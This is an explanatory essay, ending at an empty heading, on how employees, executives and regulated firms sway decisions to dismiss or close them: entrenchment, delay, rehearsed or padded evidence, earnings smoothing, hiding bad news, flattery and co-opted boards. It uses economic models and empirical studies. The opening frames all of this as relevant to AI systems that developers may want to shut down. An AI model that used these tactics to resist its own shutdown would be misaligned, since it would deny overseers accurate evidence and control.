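# How employees and regulated firms influence decisions to dismiss or shut them down

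## The decision to dismiss or close, and how its subject can affect it

Employers dismiss staff, companies cancel projects, and governments ground aircraft, close banks and shut military bases. The people and organizations facing these decisions usually try to influence them. They typically supply much of the evidence, often know the people who will decide, and can nearly always ask for more time.

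Employers, legislatures and regulators have tried many ways to limit this influence, including closure rules fixed in advance, independent commissions and payments for admitting failure. Which of these worked, and which would still work on AI systems that their developers may want to shut down?

### An ordinary dismissal

Until 2004, a Chicago public school principal who wanted to dismiss a probationary teacher typically had to document the case and go through a hearing. Jacob's *Do Principals Fire the Worst Teachers?* describes how the school district and the teachers' union signed an agreement that year removing both requirements. From then on, principals could log into a district computer system each February and tick "renew" or "nonrenew" for each of their probationary teachers. According to Education Next's *Principled Principals*, they had to give the district at least one reason for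 a nonrenewal but did not have to justify it or tell the teacher what it was.

Economists call the district the *principal*, the body that employs the teacher and may dismiss her, and they call the teacher the *agent*. (This use of "principal" is unrelated to the American term for the head of a school.) The teacher has *private information* because she knows how carefully she prepares, how many of her sick days she was actually ill, and how her lessons go when nobody is watching. The head sees only limited signs of this. Jacob matched records of teachers eligible for dismissal with records of those who were dismissed, and found that heads took account of absences, value-added scores (estimates of a teacher's effect on pupils' test results) and several demographic characteristics.

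The head teacher is also an agent. He decides on the district's behalf whether to dismiss a teacher, but he, rather than the district, has to face her and her colleagues afterwards.

### The decision rule

A simple rule captures most of what matters in such a choice. Let V be the estimated value of keeping the agent and R the expected value of a replacement. Let C be the organization's cost of making the change, such as severance pay, recruitment and disruption. Let B be the private cost to whoever decides: an unpleasant conversation, a lost friendship, an admission that the original hiring was a mistake. The decider dismisses when

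R − C − B > V.

Suppose that R = 100, C = 5, B = 2 and V = 90. The left side is 93, which is more than 90, so the agent is dismissed. The margin is only 3, so a shift of 4 in any one term can reverse the decision.

| Term | Change | New comparison | How the agent might bring it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| V, value of keeping the agent | 90 to 94 | 93 against 94: keep | Work better, or make the work look better |
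| R, value of a replacement | 100 to 96 | 89 against 90: keep | Cast doubt on the likely successors |
| C, cost to the organization | 5 to 9 | 89 against 90: keep | Become harder to replace |
| B, cost to the decider | 2 to 6 | 89 against 90: keep | Befriend the decider, or threaten a public quarrel |

V has to rise by less than 5%, while B has to triple. But B starts so low that a few lunches may be enough to triple it.

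The organization does not bear B, so judged by its interests alone the test is R − C > V. Here that is 95 against 90, and the agent should go however awkward the decider feels. The organization does bear C. Once an agent has made itself expensive to replace, the organization may be right to keep the agent, even though it would have been better off had the agent never done so. *Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) describes managers who do this through the investments they choose for the company. Economists use *entrenchment* for any action that makes an agent's removal less likely without making the agent more valuable to the principal.

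Two studies of chief executives give some idea of how large B can be. Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, modelled boards that learn about a CEO's ability over time and pay a cost to replace one. To reproduce the low rate of firing in the data, he had to assume that the average board acts as if a replacement costs shareholders at least $200 million. He attributes most of this to entrenchment and estimates that removing entrenchment would raise shareholder value by 3 percent, other things equal. Lyman (2025), in *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives*, estimated B and C separately for public companies in North America, which fire about 3 percent of their CEOs in a year. He puts C at 0.7 percent of the company's assets, or roughly $15 million for the median company. Boards behave as if the total were 4.4 percent, which leaves 3.7 percent for B, about five times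 C.

Both economists infer B from how rarely boards fire CEOs, so their estimates of B also include the effects of anything the models leave out. For example, if directors keep a CEO because of strengths that do not show up in profits, the method counts that decision as entrenchment.

In Chicago schools, the 2004 agreement reduced the paperwork for a dismissal to almost nothing. Yet the Fordham Institute's *Attention principals use your flexibility* reports that in each year from 2004–05 to 2006–07, the principals of some 30 to 40 percent of schools dismissed no probationary teachers, and these were not only high-performing schools. The principals may have been reluctant to do something unpleasant, or R may have been low. The Shanker Institute's *A Look Inside Principals' Decisions To Dismiss Teachers* points out that Chicago had about ten applicants for each open post, yet principals quite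 often hired teachers who had already been dismissed from another post, which would make sense if few of the ten were any better.

### Delay

An agent that cannot change any of the four terms can still try to delay the decision. A year's delay gives an employee another year's salary, or a power plant another year's revenue, whatever the final decision is.

Deciders find such requests hard to refuse because waiting is often sensible. Suppose the estimate V = 90 is an average: the agent is equally likely to be worth 80 or 100, and another year will show which. After waiting, the decider can replace the agent if it is worth 80, for a net 93, or keep it if it is worth 100. Waiting therefore yields 96.5 on average, compared with 93 from dismissing today, so it is better as long as the extra year reduces the value by less than 3.5. But the year may reveal nothing, and then the agent can make the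 same argument again. Company boards seem to be in roughly this position. Profits fluctuate so much for other reasons that, on Lyman's estimates, 66 percent of a board's initial uncertainty about its CEO remains after five years and 40 percent after fifteen.

A tenure reform in New York City came close to testing how deciders use the option to delay. The city's schools had long given tenure, which protects a teacher against arbitrary dismissal, to almost everyone who became eligible. From 2009–10 the city required school heads to justify each decision to grant or deny tenure, and let them postpone the decision for a year if they were not ready to make it (Education Week, 2014). Loeb, Miller and Wyckoff (2014), in *Performance Screens for School Improvement*, found that many fewer teachers then received tenure. Heads mostly extended teachers' probation instead of denying them tenure. They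 did this for about 35 percent of the teachers under consideration, according to the conference paper *Tenure Reform in New York City*. The University of Virginia, where two of the researchers worked, reported that the rate of outright denial did not change.

Extending probation still led some teachers to leave without being dismissed. Teachers on extended probation were more likely than tenured colleagues in the same school to move to another school or quit teaching in the city.

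### Honest argument and distortion

Agents who argue for their own survival are sometimes right. Suppose a teacher is worth 96 to the district, but her head teacher has watched two bad lessons and estimates V at 90. A replacement would be worth 95 after costs. She shows him a year of lesson plans and test results, he raises his estimate to 96, and she stays, so the district gains 1. Now suppose another teacher is worth 88, and the head teacher again estimates V at 90. She rehearses a lesson with her class before his visit and leaves the weak results out of her file, which also raises his estimate to 96. She stays too, and the district loses 7 by not replacing her.

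Honest argument makes V a more accurate estimate, whether V rises or falls, while distortion makes it less accurate. The head can't tell the two apart without the information he lacks, because in both cases he sees a teacher with an obvious stake in the outcome presenting persuasive evidence in her favour. The district can't solve the problem by contract either. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy*, note that an enforceable contract can depend only on information that both parties share and a court can verify, so a clause to dismiss a teacher if she secretly prepares badly would not be enforceable. A head who reacts by discounting every plea will dismiss some good teachers who told him the truth.

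Milgrom and Roberts call the resulting losses *influence costs*. These include the effort people put into swaying decisions for private benefit, the bad decisions that follow when they succeed, and whatever the organization gives up to control this behaviour. For example, a school district that refused to hear from teachers would save everyone's time and avoid being swayed by a rehearsed lesson, but it would also lose the useful information in their lesson plans.

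*Employment contracts, influence activities and efficient organization design* (Milgrom, 1987) proposed a way to choose where to accept that loss. It argued that efficient organizations limit decision makers' discretion most where a decision matters a great deal to the individuals concerned and little to the organization as a whole. Many ordinary dismissals fit that description. In the numerical example, only 3 points in 100 are at stake for the decider, while the agent could lose a livelihood. The closure of a nuclear plant doesn't fit, because wrongly closing it or wrongly keeping it open would seriously harm everybody.

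### Wrongful dismissals

So far B has been a cost of dismissing, but it can be negative when the decider is under pressure to be seen to act. If an agent is worth 97 and R − C is only 95, the organization should keep the agent. But if shareholders or newspapers are demanding a dismissal, and resisting them would cost the decider 4, then B = −4. The left side rises to 99, which is more than 97, so the decider dismisses the agent.

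Boards appear to fire CEOs for bad luck. *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation* (Jenter and Kanaan, 2015) studied 3,365 CEO departures between 1993 and 2009 and found that the probability of dismissal doubled when industry performance, over which a single CEO has little control, fell from the 90th to the 10th percentile. *Uninformative Performance Signals and Forced CEO Turnover* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) found that boards dismissed CEOs whose companies had barely negative returns more often than those whose companies had barely positive returns, although so small a difference carries no information about ability. Economists dispute how common such mistakes are, and some think the dismissal data are consistent with boards comparing each CEO fairly with rivals in the same industry.

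If principals err in this way, some resistance to dismissal is good for them. Fisman, Khurana and colleagues (2014), in *Governance and CEO Turnover*, distinguish a board's dependence on the CEO, which protects poor managers, from its insulation against shareholders, which can protect good managers who were unlucky. When shareholders mistake luck for ability, the CEOs fired by insulated boards should have better records than those fired by other boards, because insulated boards look past the headline result. The CEOs they keep should also go on to perform better. Fisman and colleagues found both patterns in dismissals at large American companies from 1994 to 2007, using takeover defences as their main measure of entrenchment. The effects were strongest where the CEO had least protection of other kinds, either because the board had many independent directors or because the CEO was new. Companies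 choose their own takeover defences, so some other difference between them may explain the result, but it is still a reason not to treat every obstacle to dismissal as a defect.

### Commitment, capture and defaults

Even a principal that judges correctly may be unable to make its intentions believable. A *commitment problem* arises when a threat or promise is useful beforehand but the principal no longer wants to carry it out when the time comes. Suppose the district announces that it will replace any teacher worth less than 95. When a teacher worth 94 comes up for review, the head compares 94 with 93 and keeps her. Teachers who foresee this have less reason to reach 95. Similarly, an employer may promise to keep anyone who admits a failure, but prefer to dismiss them once it has the admission. Credible threats do change behaviour, even when deciders rarely use them. Absences among Chicago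 teachers fell by about 10 percent under the new dismissal policy, although many heads were reluctant to use it, according to Vanderbilt University's *Teacher Absenteeism Down as Principals Get More Autonomy over Teacher Dismissal Decisions*. Where the threat is weak, the principal has to motivate the agent by other means, such as pay. Lyman estimates that average CEO pay would be 9.1 percent lower without entrenchment. Promising protection can also be worthwhile. Taylor notes that shareholders may knowingly accept a board friendly to the CEO to attract a talented one, even though they will regret it if they later want that CEO gone.

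*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates rather than the public. The public is the principal here, and the regulator decides for it whether a firm may keep operating. Capture can happen without bribery. A lenient decision brings a large gain to a few firms that follow the regulator closely, while millions of people share the loss and hardly notice it. Officials hear from those firms every week, rely on them for data and may hope to work for them later. These ties can raise B if a closure would damage an official's career, and V if the official comes to believe sincerely that a plant is safe because everyone he talks to believes it. An official persuaded by good evidence would act the same way, so leniency alone is weak proof of capture. The same is true of *forbearance*, in which a regulator leaves open a firm, often a bank, that it should close or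 restrict under its own standards.

The decision also depends on the *default outcome*, meaning what happens to the agent if nobody acts. The decision rule above assumes that the agent stays unless somebody removes it, so the trouble of acting counts in the agent's favour. If a contract or licence expires unless somebody renews it, that trouble counts against the agent. If B consists entirely of that trouble, the decider now keeps the agent only when V − B > R − C. An agent worth 94 stays when the default is staying (94 against 93) and goes when the default is expiry (92 against 95), and the organization should want it to go. But an agent worth 96 also goes when the default is expiry (94 against 95), although the organization should have kept it. The default also determines whether delay helps the agent. An agent with a permanent post benefits when the meeting is postponed, while an agent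 whose licence runs out in December needs the meeting to take place.

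## Employees who distort the evidence of their performance

The teacher who rehearsed a lesson before her head's visit raised his estimate of her by six points, because he took the lesson at face value. A more experienced head would expect rehearsal and mark every observed lesson down a little. The economist Bengt Holmström built a model that explains why teachers would keep rehearsing even though it no longer gains them anything.

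### Why expected distortion continues

Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, considered a manager whose ability nobody knows exactly, including the manager herself. Her output in a given year is

output = ability + effort + noise.

The employer sees the output but none of its three parts. It works out how much effort a manager in her position would choose, subtracts that from the output, and moves its estimate of her ability part of the way towards what is left. The fraction of the way it moves is

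w = variance of the estimate / (variance of the estimate + variance of the noise).

Suppose the employer estimates her ability at 90 with a standard deviation of 5, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and the employer expects effort worth 10. Then w = 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.2. If output is 110, the employer subtracts the 10 it expected from effort and gets 100. This is 10 above its estimate of her ability, so it raises the estimate by 2, to 92. Her pay next year follows the new estimate, so good results raise her pay even though no contract mentions them.

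Effort in this model produces something of value, but the algebra is the same if the manager instead pads the reported figure, for example by booking a sale early. Suppose that she loses the equivalent of a²/100 points in trouble and risk by padding the figure by a points, and that each point on the employer's estimate is worth one point to her. One more point of padding raises the estimate by 0.2 and adds a/50 to her loss, so she stops at a = 10. The employer can do the same calculation, so it subtracts 10 from the reported figure, and she loses 1 point for no gain.

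If she stopped padding her figures, she would still lose, because the employer would go on subtracting 10. Its estimate would fall by 2, while she would save only 1. The employer can't solve the problem by promising to trust her figures either, because padding by 10 would then bring her 2 at a cost of 1. Holmstrom compares the manager's position to a rat race, and gives the example of students who work hard for grades in a school that teaches them nothing useful.

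The employer can correct exactly for padding only because it knows how easily the manager can pad. Suppose instead that half of all managers can pad easily and add 20, while the other half refuse to pad. An employer who can't tell them apart subtracts the average of 10 from every manager's report. Its estimate of ability is then 2 too high for managers who pad and 2 too low for those who don't. Equally able managers can therefore be rated 4 apart, which is as large as the shift that reversed the dismissal in the earlier example.

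As evidence accumulates, each new result counts for less. In the example, w falls from 1/5 to 1/6 and then 1/7, so a new manager has the most to gain from influencing her results. If ability never changes, this incentive eventually disappears. If ability drifts from year to year, the employer never finishes learning about it and the incentive persists. The incentive can be good when she responds with real effort. Holmstrom finds that a manager who values the future as much as the present will settle at the efficient level of effort. But she has the same reason to pad her results if padding is the easier way to raise the figure.

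### Moving income between years

In Holmström's model, a slightly lower estimate of a manager's ability means slightly lower pay. If her employer can dismiss her, the same small drop can mean she loses her job, so she also cares about when each result appears. *A Theory of Income and Dividend Smoothing Based on Incumbency Rents* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1995) assumes that managers want to keep their positions and that recent performance counts for more than older performance in assessing the future.

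Employers should give recent results extra weight whenever ability drifts. If the yearly drift has half the variance of the noise, Holmström's formulas imply that the employer should eventually give the latest result a weight of one half. Suppose a board uses this weight, starts with an estimate of 95, and dismisses the manager if its estimate falls below 93, the value of R − C − B in the earlier example. The manager knows both years' profits in advance and can move 20 from one year to the other.

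| True profits | Reported profits | Estimate after year 1 | Estimate after year 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115, then 75 | 115, then 75 | 105 | 90 | Dismissal after year 2 |
| 115, then 75 | 95, then 95 | 95 | 95 | Manager stays |
| 75, then 115 | 75, then 115 | 85 | – | Dismissal after year 1 |
| 75, then 115 | 95, then 95 | 95 | 95 | Manager stays |

When the good year comes first, she saves 20 for the bad one. By the final review, the first year's report has a weight of only one quarter and the second year's has a weight of one half, so moving the 20 takes 5 off the final estimate and adds 10 to it. When the bad year comes first, she borrows 20 from the next year. The board would have dismissed her after an honest report, although her final estimate would have been 100 if it had kept her.

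The board can't undo this by subtracting a fixed amount, because it sees 95 and 95 whether the manager added 20 to the first year's profit or removed 20 from it. It learns the total profit but not whether the business is getting better or worse. Other figures may help. When Fudenberg and Tirole added investment to their model, they found that managers may smooth both reported income and dividends, and that the dividends may then carry information that the income report lacks.

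### Hiding bad news

An agent can also hide individual pieces of bad news, such as a complaint or a failed inspection. *A dynamic model of censorship* (Sun, 2024) describes an agent who knows whether she is competent and an evaluator who does not. A competent agent occasionally has a success, which the evaluator always sees and which proves her competence. Bad news arrives more often if the agent is incompetent, and the agent can hide each piece at a fixed cost. The evaluator decides when to dismiss her and cannot reverse the decision.

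Sun assumes that successes arrive faster than bad news, so silence counts against the agent. The evaluator's belief that she is competent drifts downwards, and he dismisses her when it reaches

p* = ρm / (ρh + γ(h − m)),

where h is the value of a competent agent, m the value of dismissing her and taking the alternative, γ the rate of successes and ρ the rate at which he discounts the future. With γ = 5, ρ = 6 and m equal to 55 percent of h, p* is 0.4. An evaluator who cared only about the present would dismiss her at 0.55, but this one waits longer because a success might still arrive. The possibility of hiding does not change the threshold. At that point only a success would persuade him to keep her, and she never hides those.

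The agent hides bad news when the damage to her reputation would hurt her more than hiding it would. With a good reputation, she can expect to keep her job for a long time, so she has a lot to lose. When her reputation is close to the level at which she would be dismissed, she stops hiding bad news because she will probably lose the job soon anyway. An evaluator therefore sees the least bad news about the agents with the best reputations.

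The effect on what he learns depends on whether bad news is conclusive. Suppose first that only incompetent agents produce it. When hiding is impossible, silence is partly reassuring, because an incompetent agent would probably have produced some bad news by now. When hiding is possible, he is less reassured by silence, and his belief that the agent is competent falls faster. The values in Sun's illustration imply that an agent who produces no news lasts about 1.0 units of time if hiding is impossible, but only 0.52 if it is possible. A competent agent has to succeed within that time, and her chance of failing rises from under 1 percent to about 7 percent. An incompetent agent gains from being able to hide bad news if hiding is easy enough, but if it is moderately difficult, she would be better off if she could credibly promise not to hide anything.

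Sun's more surprising result is that when competent agents also produce bad news, the evaluator can learn more if agents are able to hide it. Suppose competent agents receive one complaint for every three that incompetent agents receive, and the evaluator initially puts the probability that an agent is competent at 0.6. If nobody hides complaints, a single one lowers that probability to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 3), or one third. But a competent agent has more reason to hide a complaint, because she expects a success that will secure her job and fewer further complaints that she would have to spend resources to hide. Over a middle range of reputations, competent agents hide every complaint and incompetent agents hide none, so any complaint that reaches the evaluator proves incompetence. Both kinds of agent may benefit too.

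Bad news in this model is only a signal and does not itself harm the evaluator. The favourable result may therefore not apply to a hospital deciding whether to keep a surgeon, where the bad news may be an injured patient. The agent's competence is also fixed in the model. Hauser (2023), in *Censorship and reputation*, studied a firm that can invest in its quality, and found that when censorship is cheap, the firm has no credible incentive to invest and so can't maintain a reputation.

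### When an owner gains from managed reports

In Sun's model the evaluator can gain because hiding improves his information, whereas the owner in *Earnings Management and the Revelation Principle* (Arya, Glover and Sunder, 1998) gains because her information gets worse. She would like to promise a new manager that she will be patient, but she cannot commit to this because she prefers to dismiss him once she sees a bad result.

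In a numerical example, a company runs for three years. A manager works hard in his first year, at a cost to himself of 1, and then has an even chance of suiting the company. If he does, the company earns 10 in every year he stays; if not, it earns 0. Losing the job costs him 10 for each year that remains.

Suppose the owner sees each year's true earnings. If the first year brings 0, she dismisses the manager, because his replacement has an even chance of earning 10 a year. The first manager therefore faces an even chance of losing 20. To make him accept the job and work hard, she has to pay him 22 if he succeeds, since his expected pay of 11 then just covers his expected loss of 10 plus the effort cost of 1. By the same reasoning, a replacement hired for the second year needs 12, and one hired for the third needs 2. After paying them, the owner expects 7.

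Now suppose the owner relies on the manager's reports, and any overstatement in the first year must reverse in the second. A manager who earned 0 in the first year reports 10, keeps his job, and then has to report −10 in the second. The owner dismisses him a year later than before. He now stands to lose 10 rather than 20, so a payment of 12 is enough, and the owner expects 11.

Keeping an unsuitable manager for an extra year reduces expected earnings from 21.25 to 17.5, a loss of 3.75, but expected pay falls from 14.25 to 6.5, a saving of 7.75. With the other numbers unchanged, managed reports are better for her whenever losing the job costs the manager between 4.67 and 11.33 a year. If it costs him less, the saving in pay is too small to offset the loss from keeping a bad manager for the extra year.

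The benefit comes from delaying the owner's information. Arya and colleagues point out that a neutral mediator could achieve the same result by receiving truthful reports and withholding the early ones from her. Severance pay might also reduce the need for managed reports, but they exclude it by assumption and acknowledge this as a limitation. The argument also depends on the truth coming out after two years. If the manager could carry the overstatement forward indefinitely, the owner would never learn that she should replace him.

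In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, by contrast, the owner prefers true earnings. Arya and colleagues explain that the manager in that model contributes no effort and dismissing him costs nothing, so the owner has no reason to want to be patient. Which model fits a company better depends largely on how much the company has to pay people to accept the risk of dismissal.

### Evidence from chief executives

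Researchers usually look for manipulation in a company's accruals, the accounting entries that record income and costs before or after the cash changes hands. They estimate the accruals that ordinary business would produce and call the rest "discretionary". DeFond and Park (1997), in *Smoothing income in anticipation of future earnings*, found the pattern that Fudenberg and Tirole predicted. When current earnings were poor and expected future earnings were good, managers appeared to move future earnings into the current period. In the opposite case, they appeared to defer current earnings. But DeFond and Park could not rule out selection bias.

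Measurement error can also look like manipulation in these tests. Researchers can't see what profits would have been without manipulation, so they often estimate the discretionary part of reported profit and subtract it. If that estimate is 10 too high, the resulting profit figure is 10 too low, and the company looks as though it hid a bad year when it didn't.

Riahi-Belkaoui (2003), in *Anticipatory Income Smoothing and the Investment Opportunity Set*, tried to test the role of job security more directly and found that smoothing varied with it. However, he used companies' growth opportunities as a stand-in for managers' worry about their jobs, and these could affect the accounts for many other reasons.

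*Earnings Management Surrounding CEO Turnover*, a Korean study, compared 317 changes of chief executive between 2001 and 2008 with 634 companies that made no change. It measured both discretionary accruals and changes to real activities. Departing chief executives inflated earnings only when the company forced them out and promoted an insider to replace them. The wish to keep their jobs explains why executives who left peacefully did not inflate earnings, but it does not explain why it mattered whether the successor was an insider, since an executive has as much reason to resist either kind of successor.

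None of this shows whether manipulators keep their jobs longer. Hazarika, Karpoff and Nahata (2012), in *Internal corporate governance, CEO turnover, and earnings management*, found that CEOs were more likely to be forced out, and were forced out sooner, at companies with more earnings management. Voluntary departures were not related to earnings management. The pattern in forced departures held whether the company was performing well or badly, and whether the manipulation raised or lowered earnings. This suggests that boards object to the manipulation itself, or to something that goes with it, and not only to the poor results it might conceal.

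Manipulation could still help an executive who is already in danger of dismissal keep her job for longer. Suppose it lowers her risk of dismissal from 40 to 30 percent. She is still more likely to lose her job than a secure colleague who has a 5 percent risk and never manipulates the accounts, so a simple comparison would make manipulation look harmful. Hazarika and colleagues tested whether two-way causation of this sort could explain their result, and the relation between manipulation and dismissal persisted. This is evidence that manipulation isn't generally a successful way to keep a job, although it can't rule out that some executives succeed and leave little trace in the accounts.

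Smoothing may even help investors. Tucker and Zarowin (2005), in *Does Income Smoothing Improve Earnings Informativeness?*, found that share-price changes contained more information about future earnings at companies that smoothed more. Another of Arya and colleagues' examples provides one possible reason. In it, only a manager who has worked hard can forecast the next year's earnings, so only he can be sure of reporting the same figure twice. But Tucker and Zarowin's measure of smoothing depends on estimates of discretionary accruals, so the measurement problem applies here too.

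### Remedies

Unlike a threatened chief executive, a new one often has an incentive to understate profits at first. Suppose that true profits are 95 in each of her first two years and that the board will not dismiss her in the first. If she reports 75 and then 115, the board's estimate ends at 100 instead of 95, and she can blame her predecessor for the bad year. This practice, which accountants call a "big bath", also makes her predecessor's dismissal look wiser than it was.

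*Big baths around turnovers* (2023) found that such write-downs were less likely when the company retained the outgoing chief executive, who could presumably dispute the new one's account of what went wrong. Cheng, Lee and Shevlin (2016), in *Internal governance and real earnings management*, studied real earnings management, which means changing the business itself to improve the figures, for example by cutting research. American companies did less of it when the senior executives just below the chief executive had longer to go before retirement, and so would still be there when the cuts began to harm the business. They also did less of it when these executives' pay relative to the chief executive's suggested that they had more influence.

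Both remedies rely on someone who knows the business well and has a personal reason to object. But the companies in these studies chose whom to keep and promote, so those with such people may have been better run in other ways. An independent auditor has less personal interest in the outcome but can confirm what an asset cost, even if the manager still has some freedom over when to record the expense.

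A board could also judge managers on two-year averages. The average is 95 in every row of the table above, so the manager would gain nothing by moving income between the years. But the board would react more slowly to real decline. If profits fell from 115 to 75 because the manager had become worse at her job, she would keep her position because the average was still 95, whereas a board that gave more weight to the latest undistorted figure would replace her.

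## Employees who influence the supervisors and boards that judge them

Employees can influence a supervisor's judgment without changing the evidence, by flattering him, agreeing with him, doing him favours or telling him how good they are. Office workers call this managing up. A board that judges its chief executive on a two-year average gives her no reason to move profits between the years, but she can still try to win over the chairman, for example by inviting him to dinner. She can also help choose the directors who judge her.

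### What flattery achieves

Psychologists call flattery, agreement and favours *ingratiation*. They distinguish it from *self-promotion* (advertising one's own merits) and *rational persuasion* (arguing from facts). Higgins, Judge and Ferris (2003), in *Influence Tactics and Work Outcomes*, pooled earlier studies and found that people who used ingratiation or rational persuasion tended to do better at work. The correlation between ingratiation and ratings was 0.33 in laboratory studies and 0.21 in field studies. One likely reason is that a laboratory participant knows little else about the flatterer, while a supervisor has seen the employee's work for months.

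A correlation of 0.21 is modest. If ingratiation and ratings both follow a bell curve, an employee who ingratiates more than the typical colleague has a 57 percent chance of an above-average rating, compared with 50 percent if there were no relation. The outcome measures often combined interview ratings, performance ratings and signs of career success such as pay, so the figure isn't specific to annual appraisals.

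Gordon, in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on performance evaluations and a significantly stronger one on how much people liked the ingratiator, although both effects varied with the tactic and with how transparent it seemed. A supervisor who likes an employee finds it harder to dismiss her, whatever he thinks of her work. In the original example, R − C was 95, B was 2 and V was 90. Suppose a year of lunches with her supervisor adds 1 to V and 3 to B. R − C − B is now 90 and V is 91, so she stays. Anyone who checked the supervisor's ratings would find an error of only 1 point, and correcting it would lower V to 90, which is still not enough to dismiss her.

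Self-promotion seems to work better on interviewers than on supervisors. Levashina and colleagues (2014) found that it correlated at 0.26 with ratings in structured interviews, where every candidate answers the same questions, while tactics focused on the interviewer correlated at 0.13. But when Judge and Bretz (1994) surveyed past graduates of two universities, those who ingratiated themselves with supervisors had more successful careers, and those who promoted themselves had less successful ones. A supervisor can check an employee's claims against her work, whereas an interviewer has to take much of a candidate's account on trust. Barrick and colleagues (2009) found a similar contrast for impression management in general, which correlated at 0.47 with interview ratings and 0.15 with ratings of job performance.

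Much of the workplace evidence comes from questionnaires in which employees describe their own tactics, and they may not notice or admit that they flatter. If they also report how well their careers are going, a cheerful temperament could raise both answers. Causation may also run the other way, because it is easier to be charming to a boss who already likes you. In *How do I get my way?*, a later meta-analysis of 11 tactics, Lee, Han and colleagues still described consensus on their effectiveness as elusive. These studies measure ratings and careers, so they do not estimate how many dismissals ingratiation prevents.

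### Why an employer might refuse to listen

An employer who refuses to hear employees' arguments loses information but saves the working time they spend on making them. Suppose a company has one remaining post for two employees, keeping it is worth 40 to each of them, and each one's chance of keeping it equals her share of the total lobbying. An employee who spends *a* while her rival spends *b* can expect

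40a / (a + b) − a.

If her rival spends 10, her best choice is also to spend 10. Together they spend 20, and each has an even chance of keeping the post, the same as if neither had lobbied. The company gains overall only if what it learns from listening to them is worth more than 20.

How hard employees try to influence a decision depends on what they stand to lose, while the value of the information they provide depends on what the company stands to lose. Milgrom therefore advises limiting managers' discretion over decisions that matter much more to employees than to the company. Many airlines, for example, let cabin crew choose routes in order of seniority. Who flies to Honolulu matters a great deal to the crew and hardly at all to the airline.

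If the company fully compensated whoever lost the post, neither employee would have a reason to lobby. Milgrom argues that employment contracts usually fail to do this when changing jobs is costly, although severance pay partly compensates employees. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Bargaining costs, influence costs, and the organization of economic activity*, treat lobbying as a cost of having central authority, because nobody lobbies a manager who has no power to decide. Banks have the same reason to lobby a supervisor who can choose whether to close them.

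A manager who announces that he won't listen to employees has a commitment problem, because when one of them brings him something important, he is better off hearing it. Employees who expect this will keep preparing things to tell him. To stop this, the company has to make listening pointless, for instance by fixing the criterion for the decision in advance or by giving the decision to someone the employees can't reach.

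Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts (1992) argue in *Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes* that the prospect of layoffs makes lobbying worse. In the contest above, each employee spends a quarter of what is at stake, so two people competing for an office worth 4 to each of them would spend 1 each, while two competing to keep a job worth 40 would spend 10 each. A growing company can find another post for most of those who lose out, but a shrinking one can't. A failing division's staff therefore have the most to gain from pressing headquarters for money, and a company may sell the division partly to end the lobbying.

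However, *Synergies and Internal Agency Conflicts* (Fulghieri and Hodrick, 2006) shows that belonging to a larger company can sometimes reduce this sort of behaviour. In the paper's model, a divisional manager can make her division less attractive to a buyer, but doing so also hurts her somewhat, so she does it only if it will prevent a sale. Suppose the division is worth 95 to its owner and 100 to a buyer, and she can reduce its value to the buyer to 90. She does, and the owner keeps a division it should have sold. Now suppose the division belongs to a parent company that it fits badly, so keeping it is worth only 85. The parent would sell even at 90, so she has no reason to spoil the sale, and the parent receives 100.

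### Layoffs by seniority

Many union contracts require employers to lay off the most recently hired workers first. Two employees competing for a post can't change their hiring dates, so the outcome is certain and they can spend their time working instead of lobbying. A formula based on performance would also remove the manager's discretion, but it would give employees a reason to inflate their figures.

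Under a seniority rule, the company may dismiss the wrong person. Suppose the longer-serving employee is worth 84 and the newer one 96. The rule loses 12 by keeping the longer-serving employee. Hearing both employees would be worse, because it would use up 20 even if it always led to the right decision. If they differed by 30, the company should hear them. The rule therefore suits jobs in which employees differ little, or in which a hearing would reveal little about how they differ.

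Seniority rules can also increase the number of layoffs, because newer employees usually earn less. A school district that has to save $400,000 must dismiss eight teachers who earn $50,000 each, but only five who earn $80,000. The rules also weaken the incentive that made Holmström's manager work hard, because a teacher near the top of the list is safe from layoffs however she teaches, and one at the bottom can't save her job by teaching well. Employees can still lobby over how many layoffs there should be and which departments should have them.

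### Directors who owe their seats to the chief executive

Seniority is no help in deciding whether to dismiss a chief executive, since a company has only one. Somebody has to judge her, and she usually has some say in who that is. Shareholders formally elect the directors, but they nearly always elect the candidates on the company's list, and at the very least she approves the list. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, measure her influence with a simple fraction:

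co-option = directors who joined after the CEO took office / all directors.

In large and medium-sized American companies from 1996 to 2010, an average of 47 percent of directors had joined the board after the CEO took office. Sixty-nine percent of directors were independent by the usual definition, meaning that they neither worked for the company nor had other close ties to it, but a director can meet that definition and still owe her seat to the CEO.

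Boards dismiss CEOs more often after poor share returns, but Coles and colleagues found that this link is weaker when more of the directors are co-opted. They measured each company's return over the previous year relative to the market and counted a departure as forced if the CEO was under 60. When co-option rose by one standard deviation from its average, roughly the difference between five and eight co-opted directors on a board of ten, the link weakened by almost two-thirds. On a fully co-opted board, only about 7 percent of the link remained.

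Boards responded more strongly to poor returns when more of their independent directors had joined before the CEO. Independent directors who joined after her seemed to behave like other co-opted directors, and the overall proportion of independent directors made little difference. In 2002, the New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ began to require a majority of independent directors. This may have had the awkward side effect of increasing co-option, because companies that fell short added new directors, who joined after the CEO. Coles and colleagues used this outside push to test whether co-option caused the patterns they had found, and report broadly consistent results.

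Co-option rises with a CEO's tenure, and a CEO who has lasted many years may simply be good at the job. Coles and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the part of co-option that tenure does not predict. The link between performance and dismissal was still weaker when co-option was higher, but this result was not statistically significant in one version of the test, which also allowed other features of the board to affect the link.

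Co-option can weaken the link between performance and dismissal without making dismissals less common. In the main estimates, a CEO with average returns was more likely to lose her job when co-option was higher. This may reflect timing more than the directors' attitudes, because the estimates compare different years at the same company and co-option is necessarily low when a CEO is new. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, a review, cites a 2019 study by Chen and colleagues in which co-opted directors did make dismissal less likely.

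### Boards protected from shareholders

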